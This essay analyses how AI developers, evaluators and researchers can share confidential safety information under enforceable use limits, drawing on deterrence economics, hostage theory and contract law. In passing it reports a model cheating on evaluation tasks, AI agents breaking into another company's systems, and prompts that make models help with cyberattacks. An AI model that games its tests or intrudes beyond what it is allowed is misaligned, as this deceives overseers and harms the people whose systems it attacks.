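# Sharing Confidential AI Safety Information with Third Parties under Enforceable Use Restrictions

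## What conditional disclosure is and what it must prevent

Conditional disclosure means giving someone confidential information only after they accept limits on its use and consequences for breaking them. In AI safety, the information might be a company's records of how it trained a model, or an outsider's discovery of a way to make a model help with a weapon. Often the people who need this information to judge or reduce a risk lack it, and the people who hold it have reasons, some of them good, not to publish it.

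An AI developer might claim that it removed texts on growing dangerous pathogens from a new model's training data. An outside evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, can question the model and find that it answers badly. Bad answers would fit the developer's claim, but they would also fit a model that learned the material and later learned to refuse. The unpublished training records would help settle the matter, but they also show which data the developer chose, how it mixed them and how much computing power it used, all of which a rival would like to know.

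Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who know about training data, internal test results and safeguards can interpret their own results better and check a company's claims, but that the same knowledge exposes design and training choices that competitors could steal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. One source added that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risk, so a developer cannot always share the evidence while withholding the intellectual property.

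### The parts of an arrangement

Any conditional disclosure has the same eight parts, whether or not the parties write all of them down.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Discloser | The party that holds the information and grants access to it | The AI developer |
| Recipient | The party that gets access and promises to respect the limits | The evaluator |
| Information | What the recipient may see | Records of how the developer chose and filtered the data for one model |
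| Permitted purpose | What the recipient may do with the information | Judging whether the model could help someone to grow a pathogen |
| Safeguards | Measures that make a breach harder | Reading the records only on the developer's own computers |
| Means of detecting breach | Ways of finding out that someone broke a limit | A log of the files that each reader opened |
| Sanction | What the recipient suffers for a breach | Loss of access, money or professional standing |
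| Decider | The person or body that settles disputes | A mediator whom both sides accept, or a court |

Most of these appear in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of the leading developers. Each agreement would state what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, when the company may withdraw access, and what the consequences of misuse are. Disputes about scope would go to quick, independent mediation.

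The discloser need not be the party the information is about. A data custodian, such as a statistical agency or the operator of a health database, holds sensitive records for others and decides who may use them. The recipient may be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

A use restriction limits the purposes for which a recipient may use information that it lawfully holds, whereas an access rule governs who may see the information. Locks and passwords enforce access rules well but do little to enforce use restrictions. For example, they cannot stop an evaluator who reads the training records with permission from advising a rival on its choice of data the following year. A secure environment, which is a controlled room or computer system where recipients can analyse data but cannot freely copy them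 out, reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because recipients can still remember what they read.

Detection has a similar limit. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there, but these trails don't record what happens to a file after it leaves the server. When several organisations have read the same file, proof that it leaked is not proof against any one of them. That requires attribution, which means showing which recipient was the source of a leak or misuse.

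Financial sanctions include liquidated damages, bonds and deposits. Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties set in the contract as payment for a breach, and the discloser must still collect it. A bond is money, or a guarantor's promise of money, that the recipient loses if it breaches a stated obligation. A deposit is a bond that the recipient pays in cash in advance and gets back if it meets the obligation. The amount needed depends on how much the recipient would gain from a breach and how likely the discloser is to notice it.

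### Why information is unlike lent property

A conditional disclosure agreement resembles an agreement to lend someone a microscope, but information can't be returned in the same way. The microscope's owner can see that it is gone, inspect it when it comes back, and know that the borrower no longer has it. An evaluator who returns a developer's laptop still knows what was on it. If the evaluator also copied the files, the originals are still in place, so the developer won't notice anything missing.

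Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains how these properties affect a market. Because information costs very little to pass on, any single buyer can reproduce it and destroy the owner's monopoly, so an owner without special legal protection cannot simply sell it on the open market. Legal rights help only partly, because productive use of information reveals some of it, employees carry it from firm to firm, and an item of information is very hard to define sharply enough to tell it from others that sound similar. These limits apply directly to AI companies.

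Arrow then described a paradox for the buyer, now usually called the disclosure problem. A buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, but by then he has acquired it for free. The paradox would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the *use* of the information. Where those rights are incomplete, the buyer has to rely on a rougher estimate, such as the average past value of that kind of information.

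Evaluators seldom buy information to profit from it, so they fit Arrow's market only loosely, but they face the same order of events that he described. A researcher who writes to a company "I can get past your model's safeguards" cannot prove it without showing the method, and after that the company needs nothing more from the researcher. The company therefore has to agree to any restrictions before it sees the method, and those restrictions may cover something that its own staff had already found but could not easily prove afterwards was theirs. An evaluator likewise accepts limits on its other work before it knows whether the training records contain anything that matters.

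Conditional disclosure is in effect an attempt to create by contract a right to control how information is used after it is handed over. Arrow said such a right would remove the paradox, but he doubted how far the law could secure it, and those doubts apply to conditional disclosure too.

### Three flows

In the example, a developer shares information with an evaluator. Outside parties also share information with developers under similar conditions, as do developers with each other. The most worrying breach is different in each case.

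A developer may share confidential information with an evaluator or regulator. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, obtained non-public information from four competitors: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working text a model produces before its answer), and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote private reports before the public one. When one organisation holds four rivals' secrets, the obvious danger is that one company's information reaches another. Disclosure can also harm people outside the agreement. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, notes that a test for discriminatory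 loan recommendations may require applicants' personal data. If the evaluator misused that data, a payment to the developer would not compensate the applicants.

**From an outside researcher or a government to a developer.** Here the developer must make the promise. A researcher who finds that a certain style of prompt makes several companies' models help with a cyberattack may tell one company on condition that it uses the finding to repair its own model, and not to develop the capability further or exploit a rival's weakness. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for such findings, loosely modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. "Finders" would report to a government coordinator, which would pass serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act. The defenders would have as much time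 as possible to respond before the information became public. A simple ban on further use would be too broad, because it would block responses like the one in the proposal's worked example where government and developers use a newly found hacking ability to defend critical infrastructure. The finder also takes a risk by coming forward, since, as NTIA observes, researchers who probe AI systems can face claims of copyright infringement or breach of contract.

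**From one developer to another.** In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted categories of use, including threat detection, model evaluations and incident response. The agreement depends almost entirely on restricting use, because every recipient is a competitor with the skill to profit from what it learns. Some permitted uses are hard to distinguish from others that the list doesn't cover. For example, recipients may generate synthetic data to train away known safety gaps, but an outsider would struggle to tell this from training that also makes the model more capable. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements at its member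 firms, though this is the industry's own account. The brief doesn't name a penalty for use outside the list or a way to discover it.

### Four failures

The failure that developers mention most is a **leak**, in which information reaches someone who had no permission to have it. Leaks can happen without anyone breaking a promise. In a post on its own security, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. A penalty for dishonesty would have made no difference in either case. Information can also leak through ordinary conversation. In a separate description of its practices, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, with the strictest limited to certain staff, chiefly to prevent accidental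 disclosure in conversation and through computer systems. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who serve several developers may unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

**Use for a forbidden purpose** can happen even if the recipient never passes the information on. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with access to a version of a model that refuses nothing could ask it for help with a cyberattack. A developer could also take a competitor's warning about a dangerous capability as a hint about what to build. The second misuse would be much harder to detect, because the evidence would lie in the developer's own research decisions.

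**Suppression** means findings the public needs do not become public. **Refusal to share** means the recipient never gets the information. Both problems get less attention in contracts, and rules against leaks and misuse can make them worse.

A confidentiality clause meant to prevent leaks can give a developer a veto over what an evaluator publishes. In its post evaluating OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) stated that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information. There is no sign that OpenAI used this veto to hide bad news, and the post reports that METR caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. But readers can judge only what passed the review. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information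 without the developer's consent.

Heavier penalties could have the same effect. An evaluator that faces a heavy penalty for publishing a trade secret, and none for omitting a sentence, will leave out any sentence it is unsure about. If trade secrets and risk evidence overlap, as Reuters' source said, some of those sentences will contain important risk evidence. The usual way to protect trade secrets is redaction, the removal of specified information from a report before publication, but a developer can also use it to hide embarrassing findings. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

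Suppression can also happen without a contract clause. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

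Physical precautions have their own drawbacks. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion is having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work. But Brundage and colleagues argue that the company should be unable to observe or influence the tests, since otherwise it can prepare its models for them. Reuters also mentions barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would close one route for information to reach a rival but shrink an already small supply of qualified people.

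Weaker protection would not necessarily bring more openness. Anthropic lets METR's embedded team see most of what its own risk assessors see, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds its models' architecture by default, for fear of leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. Better protection against leaks might well have led Anthropic to share more. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that companies stop sharing information with each other when they expect regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive loss. It advises that voluntary sharing should not trigger duties to report to government. The incentive it describes is plausible, but its members are the companies that would have to report, and findings shared through a channel that regulators cannot use can stay hidden. Protection seems to increase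 sharing up to some point and to limit how far the results spread beyond it, and drafting is difficult because the same clause often does both.

### Full publication and secrecy

The best reason for full publication is that it lets anyone check the evidence and gives nobody the power to decide which findings others receive, so leaks and suppression are no longer problems. Arrow also argues on economic grounds that if passing information on costs nothing, it is efficient to give existing information to everyone for free. But he added that free distribution provides no incentive to produce more information. A developer that had to publish every internal safety test might therefore run fewer of them. Arrow's argument also assumes that wider use is beneficial, whereas wider use of instructions for making a pathogen is harmful.

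The case for secrecy is strongest when one misuse could kill many people, because no sanction afterwards could make up for it, and each new recipient adds staff who may talk and servers that someone may attack. But secrecy also leaves the developer as the only judge of its own safety. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They do not think that publication alone would solve this problem, partly because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and partly because only experts can interpret them.

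A developer can share some parts of its safety information more widely than others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version of the audit report and giving the full text to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator.

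## Theory: when a recipient has reason to keep the promise

Because an evaluator can't unlearn a developer's training records, the developer has to rely on the evaluator's later choices. The standard economic analysis of such choices follows Becker (1974), who assumed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose rather than in their basic motives. Becker meant the analysis to cover all violations, from murder to tax evasion and traffic offences, and it extends easily to breaking a promise about information.

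### The deterrence condition

Suppose a rival developer would pay the evaluator for advice that draws on those records. The evaluator has to weigh its gain from this misuse, G, against the chance of punishment, p, and the size of the punishment. Becker measured p as the share of offences that end in a conviction. For misuse of information, it helps to split p into the chance that the discloser detects the misuse (d) and the chance that the discloser can then show which recipient was responsible (a, for attribution), so p = d × a.

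Let S be everything the evaluator would lose on being found out even without a bond, such as future access and other clients. If the evaluator keeps G whatever happens, and cares only about the average outcome, it will keep its promise when

G ≤ pS.

Take some invented figures: G is $2 million, d is 0.5, a is 0.4 and S is $3 million. Then p is 0.2 and the expected loss is only $0.6 million, so misuse pays $1.4 million on average. A bond, B, adds to what the evaluator can lose:

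G ≤ p(B + S), or equivalently B ≥ G/p − S.

With these figures, the bond has to be at least $7 million, three and a half times the gain, because four in five misuses would go unpunished.

The bond could be smaller if a court also made the evaluator hand over its gain. The evaluator would then keep G only when it escaped punishment, so the condition would become (1 − p)G ≤ p(B + S) and the bond would fall to $5 million. But a gain from information is often hard to take back. It may be a job offer, or a year that a rival saved on its own research.

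S can also be small, because losing future access only hurts a recipient that expects to want it. *Conditional Recall* (2025), reviewing earlier work on commitment, notes that reputation works as a safeguard only when monitoring is accurate and the players are patient. If the evaluator is about to close and its staff are about to join AI companies, S may be close to zero, and the bond would then have to rise to $10 million.

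Research on corruption has also used the idea of giving people something to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to keep police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. In the version that Olken (2017) presents in his *Corruption Lecture*, the employer detects a bribe with probability p, and an official who is caught earns only the lower wage available elsewhere. If an official who isn't caught keeps both the job and the bribe, honesty pays when the job's wage exceeds the outside wage by at least (1 − p)/p times the bribe. At p = 0.2, a $10,000 bribe calls for a premium of $40,000. According to *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), an online summary of the article, the government can recover this cost by charging officials an entrance fee. An official who pays the fee has in effect posted a bond.

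A developer could do something similar by paying an evaluator so well that the evaluator would hate to lose the work. That would raise S without tying up any of the evaluator's money. But it would also make the evaluator more reluctant to publish bad news about the developer, so a measure against misuse would increase the risk that findings are suppressed.

### When nobody can tell who leaked

Now suppose that ten evaluators have read the same file and nothing in a leaked copy shows which of them leaked it. If the discloser accuses one of them at random, a falls to 0.1 and p to 0.05, and the bond has to rise from $7 million to $37 million. Even this is optimistic, because a court that asks whether a particular evaluator was more likely than not the source would find against none of the ten. In that case a is zero, and no bond is large enough to deter anyone. Marking each recipient's copy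 can raise a, but it doesn't help when a recipient misuses what it remembers.

In theory, a huge penalty can make up for weak detection. This saves money, because in Becker's model spending on police and courts rises with the probability of conviction. *Employee crime and the monitoring puzzle* draws from his model the conclusion that deterrence is cheapest with an infinitesimal chance of detection and an arbitrarily large punishment, and considers how well this describes employers' treatment of dishonest staff. Applied to conditional disclosure, this approach would mean few access logs, unmarked copies and very large bonds.

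Becker himself reported that people with judicial experience commonly say offences respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to a change in its severity. This is a reason to doubt the calculation above, in which only the product of the two matters, so that doubling p has exactly the same effect as doubling B + S. If they are right, and recipients resemble the offenders they see in court, a $37 million bond with a 5 per cent chance of punishment would deter less than a $7 million bond with a 20 per cent chance. Very large bonds also have practical problems, because honest recipients sometimes lose them and many recipients can't afford them.

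### Honest recipients can lose the bond too

A discloser may blame the wrong evaluator, or the person deciding the dispute may treat a permitted use as a breach. Let q be the chance that an honest recipient loses B and S in this way, and let p now be the total chance that a dishonest one does. Honesty then costs q(B + S) on average, while misuse brings in G − p(B + S). Honesty is the better choice when

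G ≤ (p − q)(B + S).

Deterrence depends on how much a recipient lowers its risk of punishment by keeping its promise. A procedure that punished recipients equally often whether or not they kept their promises would deter nobody, however large the bond.

In the example, a wrongful forfeiture rate of 1 per cent raises the necessary bond only slightly, to about $7.5 million, but the honest recipient now bears a cost. If its capital costs 8 per cent a year more than the deposit earns, tying up $7.5 million costs about $0.6 million a year. The 1 per cent chance of losing B and S, together worth about $10.5 million, adds $0.1 million on average, for a total of roughly $0.7 million a year. The table shows how strongly this total depends on attribution.

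| Chance of tracing a detected misuse (a) | Chance of punishment (p) | Bond if q = 0 | Bond if q = 0.01 | Yearly cost to an honest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $37m | $47m | $4.3m |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | $7m | $7.5m | $0.7m |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | $2m | $2.1m | $0.2m |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | $1m | $1.1m | $0.1m |

Doubling a from 0.4 to 0.8 would save the honest recipient almost $0.5 million a year, so the two sides should be willing to spend up to that amount on better attribution before they resort to a larger bond.

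An honest evaluator will decline to take part if access is worth less to it than this yearly cost. For example, one whose contract leaves a surplus of $0.5 million after ordinary expenses would lose about $0.2 million a year by accepting, so it would refuse unless the developer raised the fee. Now consider a dishonest evaluator with the same contract and a buyer who offers $3 million for the secrets. After the cost of the bond and the expected punishment it still comes out about $0.8 million ahead, so it accepts. A bond that the discloser sized for a $2 million temptation can drive away the honest evaluator and keep the one with the better offer. (The remedy isn't simply a larger bond, since that drives away still more honest recipients.)

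The risk of wrongful forfeiture also gives an evaluator reason to leave out sentences it isn't sure are allowed. If including a sentence in a public report adds one percentage point to the chance that the evaluator loses everything, its expected loss rises by about $105,000. An evaluator might accept that to publish a central finding about a dangerous model, but few would accept it for a useful detail.

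The bond's duration also matters, because a recipient can use what it knows years after returning the files, and p includes only detection that happens while the discloser can still claim the money. Holding a $7.5 million deposit for five years would cost the evaluator about $3 million in capital charges alone. A shorter period is cheaper but gives a dishonest recipient more reason to wait until the bond expires before misusing the information.

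### Recipients with too little money

So far we have assumed that the evaluator can pay whatever it owes under the contract. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined what happens when the party at fault can't pay. Someone with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and the option to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may also spend too little on making it safe.

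Suppose the evaluator has $4 million and signs a contract with liquidated damages of $7 million. It can lose only the $4 million plus the $3 million of S, so at p = 0.2 its expected loss is $1.4 million, and misuse is profitable again. A deposit would show the discloser that the money exists and save the trouble of collecting it, but an evaluator with $4 million can't deposit $7 million.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from that of the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had often used the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters for the size of a bond because a discloser can offset a low chance of catching the evaluator by asking for more money, but only until the evaluator's money runs out. After that, the discloser can restore deterrence only by raising p or reducing G. Deterring the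 evaluator with $4 million would require p to be at least 0.29. If d stays at 0.5, the discloser would have to be able to trace 57 per cent of the misuses it detected.

An insurer or guarantor could promise the money instead. Shavell shows that this helps only if the insurer can see how carefully the insured party behaves and set its price accordingly. If it can't, compulsory full insurance removes the reason to take care, since the insured party pays the same premium either way and loses nothing in an accident. An insurer could check whether an evaluator encrypts its files, but would find it much harder to learn what the evaluator's staff discuss privately with a rival. A guarantor that can recover its payment from the evaluator avoids this problem, but only up to the amount the evaluator can pay.

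Limited assets also make voluntary insurance unattractive. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium insuring losses he would never have paid. A discloser therefore can't assume that a poor recipient will buy suitable cover voluntarily.

The discloser might refuse to deal with anyone who has less than a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes people who could pay for the *expected* harm of an activity but not for the worst case. In his example, a chemical plant has expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some operators who would willingly pay the $100,000 and might take reasonably good care. Shavell repeats in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) that such rules can undesirably exclude parties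 with few assets. In AI evaluation, they would tend to exclude university groups and small nonprofits.

Liability can also extend to someone with more money, as when an employer pays for harm that an employee causes. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the degree that the richer party can control the other's conduct. The same reasoning points to a weakness in bonds that organisations post. If an employee secretly sells a developer's secrets for $2 million, the employee keeps the money and the organisation loses the bond. The bond gives the organisation a reason to choose and supervise its staff carefully, but the employee worries mainly about their job and career. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, but Shavell notes that they are costly for society to impose.

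### Who should receive a forfeited bond

Letting the discloser keep the bond after a breach can go wrong, even though it seems natural because the discloser is the one harmed. The economist Oliver Williamson explained why in his work on "hostages", his term for anything valuable that one party to an exchange puts at risk to support its promise. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985), which reworks a 1983 article, describes a supplier that must buy equipment useful for only one customer. If the customer cancels its order, the supplier loses the cost of that equipment, k. To reassure the supplier, the customer can offer a hostage that the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. The customer values the hostage at h, and the supplier values it at αh, where α lies between 0 and 1.

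Williamson found that the arrangement works as well as a merger of the two companies when h = k and α = 1. The customer then cancels only when the order isn't worth filling, and the supplier doesn't lose from a cancellation. The customer also benefits from giving the hostage, because the supplier offers better terms in return. Likewise, an evaluator might get deeper access by posting a bond than by asking for trust. This could matter when a developer withholds its models' architecture for fear of leaks.

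Both sides value a cash hostage equally. Williamson thought this created a danger of what he called contrived cancellation, in which the holder provokes a breach to keep the money. The holder might, for instance, withhold information that the other side needs while still obeying the letter of the contract. Drawing on the legal scholars Clarkson, Miller and Muris, he added that such conduct is hard to detect or prove. A developer that wanted an evaluator's bond could label confidential files badly and wait for the evaluator to make a mistake.

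In the running example, a developer with a 10 per cent chance of winning a false claim for a $7.5 million bond can expect to gain $0.75 million from trying, which may well exceed its legal costs. If such claims raised q from 1 to 10 per cent, the honest evaluator's expected loss from wrongful forfeiture would rise from $0.1 million to over $1 million a year. Deterrence would also weaken, because keeping the promise would protect the evaluator less from forfeiture. The developer might even be able to put pressure on the evaluator without bringing a claim, by mentioning the possibility while the two sides were discussing an unfavourable draft report.

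Williamson's solution is the "ugly princess". A king who loves two daughters equally and must offer one as a hostage should offer the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. In his notation, h is high and α is low. The monetary equivalent is a bond that goes to a third party, such as a charity that neither side controls, if the recipient breaches. The recipient loses as much as if the bond went to the discloser, but the discloser gains nothing from a false allegation. However, the discloser also has less reason to pay for investigating a real breach, which could lower p.

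*Williamson (1983)* (2016), an informal online note on the original article, rejects the hostage argument, arguing that what matters is whether the holder would find it worthwhile to keep or return the hostage when the time came. This dismisses the whole idea too quickly, but a bond agreement does have to deal with the holder's incentive to keep the money. Someone other than the discloser can hold it and release it according to fixed rules. That person needs watching too. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Akbarpour and Li on auctioneers who exploit what they learn while running an auction, as an example of a supposedly neutral party that pursues its own interests.

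### Deterring a leak and paying for it

The bond formula doesn't include the harm a leak causes. If the developer would lose $50 million from a leak and the evaluator would gain $2 million, a $7 million bond is enough to deter the evaluator but covers only 14 per cent of the developer's loss. A $50 million bond would cover the whole loss, but it would cost an honest evaluator about $4.5 million a year and is larger than deterrence requires. If the developer would lose only $1 million, the bond must still be $7 million to deter the evaluator, and a court might regard that as disproportionate.

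Accidental leaks widen the gap, because the recipient gains nothing from them that a bond could outweigh. A bond can still encourage a recipient to take precautions, but the wording of the obligation matters. Shavell shows that a party with limited assets has a stronger incentive to take precautions under negligence, where it pays only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any accident it causes.

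For example, suppose a leak would cost the developer $10 million, and a precaution costing the evaluator $300,000 would cut the chance of a leak from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $500,000 in expected harm. But suppose the evaluator has only $4 million. If it must pay for any leak, the precaution saves it just $200,000 (5 per cent of $4 million), so it won't take it. If taking the precaution frees it from liability, it saves $400,000 (10 per cent of $4 million), so it will. A bond that the recipient loses for neglecting named precautions can therefore produce more care than an equally large bond that it loses after any leak, although the developer receives nothing if a leak happens despite those precautions.

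Shavell treats compensating victims as a separate problem, with remedies such as a public fund or insurance that the victims buy. A developer could insure some of its own losses, but people whose records an evaluator mishandles usually don't know that they need insurance. Where information could help someone kill many people, the discloser also has to consider recipients whose motives aren't financial. A G of $2 million may be accurate for most evaluators but useless for predicting what one who wants to cause harm would do.

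### Promises that depend on each other

A bond is needed because the recipient can break its promise after it has the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied what parties could achieve if they could make promises they couldn't break. In their model, each player has private information and can prove it to another player or stay silent, but can't lie. Before anyone discloses anything, each player chooses a binding rule that determines whom it discloses its information to and how it then acts. Each rule can depend on the other players' rules.

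*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains the advantage of a conditional promise with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player can exploit the other's unconditional promise to cooperate, but a promise to cooperate if the other side does can solve the problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this approach to the disclosure of secrets.

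Their main example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, concerns two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers to divide it, and Country 2 can accept or fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong Country 2 goes to war even though both sides would avoid the costs of fighting by agreeing on a fairer division.

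Inspectors could show Country 1 that Country 2's army is strong. In many economic models, strong parties prove their strength when they can, and everyone else infers that those who stay silent are weak. But in this example the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is Country 2's weak point. Country 1 currently has to guess, and with even odds, it doesn't attack either site because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection it would know where to attack. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the war takes place.

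An AI developer whose safety evidence also contains trade secrets may keep it private for the same reason.

With conditional disclosure, Country 2 can refuse to admit the inspectors unless Country 1's rule already binds it to spare the weak point and to offer a division that reflects the army's true strength. Under any other rule, Country 1 learns nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that players can reach any feasible outcome in which each player, given its own information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others jointly punished it and told it nothing. This includes every efficient outcome that meets that condition, where efficient means that no player could do better without another doing worse.

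Forges (2013) proved an earlier theorem for players who can make binding conditional promises but can't prove their private information. Outcomes in her model must also give no player a reason to lie, which rules out every efficient outcome in some bargaining problems. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because a player can adopt a rule that requires proof. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will choose an efficient outcome. There may be several efficient outcomes that each side could call fair, and the players may fail to agree on one.

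Promises that depend on each other also risk becoming circular, with each side waiting to see whether the other will disclose. The rules in the theorem avoid this by cooperating only with particular rules identified in advance, so they punish a player whose rule differs from the expected one even if it would have behaved the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that looks at behaviour. With a small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates without checking. Otherwise it runs the other players' programs to see whether they would disclose and cooperate with it. The process stops because some round of checking eventually ends in unconditional cooperation. The drawback is that a player can exploit the program slightly, by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff if ε is 1 per cent.

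Human institutions can avoid this circularity more simply, by having both sides sign the same document. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that most conditional commitment devices in society may work this way, taking effect only once several parties consent. A contract between a developer and an evaluator can thus follow the order of events in the model, committing both sides before either reveals anything.

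A contract can't reproduce all the conditions in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model. They state that neither human institutions nor AI systems today have the transparency and the ability to commit that their result requires. In the model, a player's rule controls what it does after it learns a secret, but an evaluator that has signed a contract can still breach it, and punishment comes later and with a probability well below one. The model also guarantees that disclosed information is true, whereas an evaluator can study the training records it receives but may be unable to tell whether the developer left some out. Neither organisation can read the other's real intentions the way one program can read another's code.

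Even for AI agents, showing the code that contains a promise might reveal the secret the promise was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box where they can inspect each other and report only what the rules allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The box is only a proposal, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cautions that cryptographic tools for making commitments introduce security and integrity risks of their own. It also cites work showing that agents able to simulate each other can end up worse off, because simulation lets them make new threats as well as check promises.

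## Law: which restrictions courts and AI statutes enforce

A bond deters an evaluator only if a court will let the discloser keep the money. American courts generally refuse when the sum is much larger than the harm, as it often must be to deter misuse. Trade secret law provides some of the missing deterrence. AI statutes mostly address developers that withhold information outsiders need, and contain much less about recipients that misuse it.

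### What a discloser can win in court

In a nondisclosure agreement, a recipient promises to keep information secret and usually to use it only for a stated purpose. If an evaluator signs one, reads a developer's training records and then advises a rival, the developer can ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids further disclosure or use. Disobeying the injunction is contempt of court, which can lead to fines or prison.

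An injunction works best before the information has spread, so the developer has to discover the breach in time. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the developer must also show that money would not make up for the harm. It will struggle to stop people outside the agreement from publishing what they receive. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording.

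The developer can claim damages too, but only for losses it can prove with reasonable certainty. If the rival's next model is better than its last, the developer has to show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator's advice and what sales it lost as a result, and most of the evidence will be in the rival's files.

Courts occasionally take away the gain from a breach instead. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review his contract required. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from the book, although the government did not rely on any claim that it revealed secrets. The House of Lords reached a similar result over a Soviet spy's memoirs in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), but reserved the remedy for exceptional cases.

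Making a recipient give up what it gained is often not enough to deter misuse. In the running example, with a one in five chance of punishment and $3 million of future work at stake, misuse is still profitable.

### When a bond counts as a penalty

The developer can avoid having to prove its loss if the contract sets the sum owed for a breach, known as liquidated damages. American courts widely follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by a private body, the American Law Institute. Its § 356 requires the sum to be reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts won't enforce an unreasonably large sum, which is considered a penalty, because contract law aims to compensate the injured party and not to punish the other one.

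Losses from a breach of confidentiality are hard to prove, and courts give parties more room to estimate a loss in advance when it is hard to measure. But a court can still refuse to enforce the agreed sum if it is the same for every breach. In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), Judge Richard Posner explained that a single sum for breaches of obviously different seriousness is not a reasonable effort to estimate harm. An evaluator that would lose $7 million whether it sold the training records or forgot to lock a laptop would have a good argument that the sum is an unenforceable penalty.

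Section 356 is stricter about bonds, because a court will not enforce a penal bond beyond the loss the breach caused. The evaluator that could gain $2 million from misuse needs to post a $7 million bond to be deterred. That bond is enforceable in full if the misuse costs the developer $50 million, but if the loss is only $1 million, the developer can keep only $1 million of it. The evaluator's expected loss then falls to $0.8 million, which is less than the $2 million it could gain.

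The rule is most harmful when a breach mainly hurts people outside the agreement. If a researcher misuses patients' records, the database operator may have suffered no loss that a court would count. Similarly, a scientist who shares a dangerous method with a laboratory on strict conditions has no sales to lose if the laboratory breaks those conditions.

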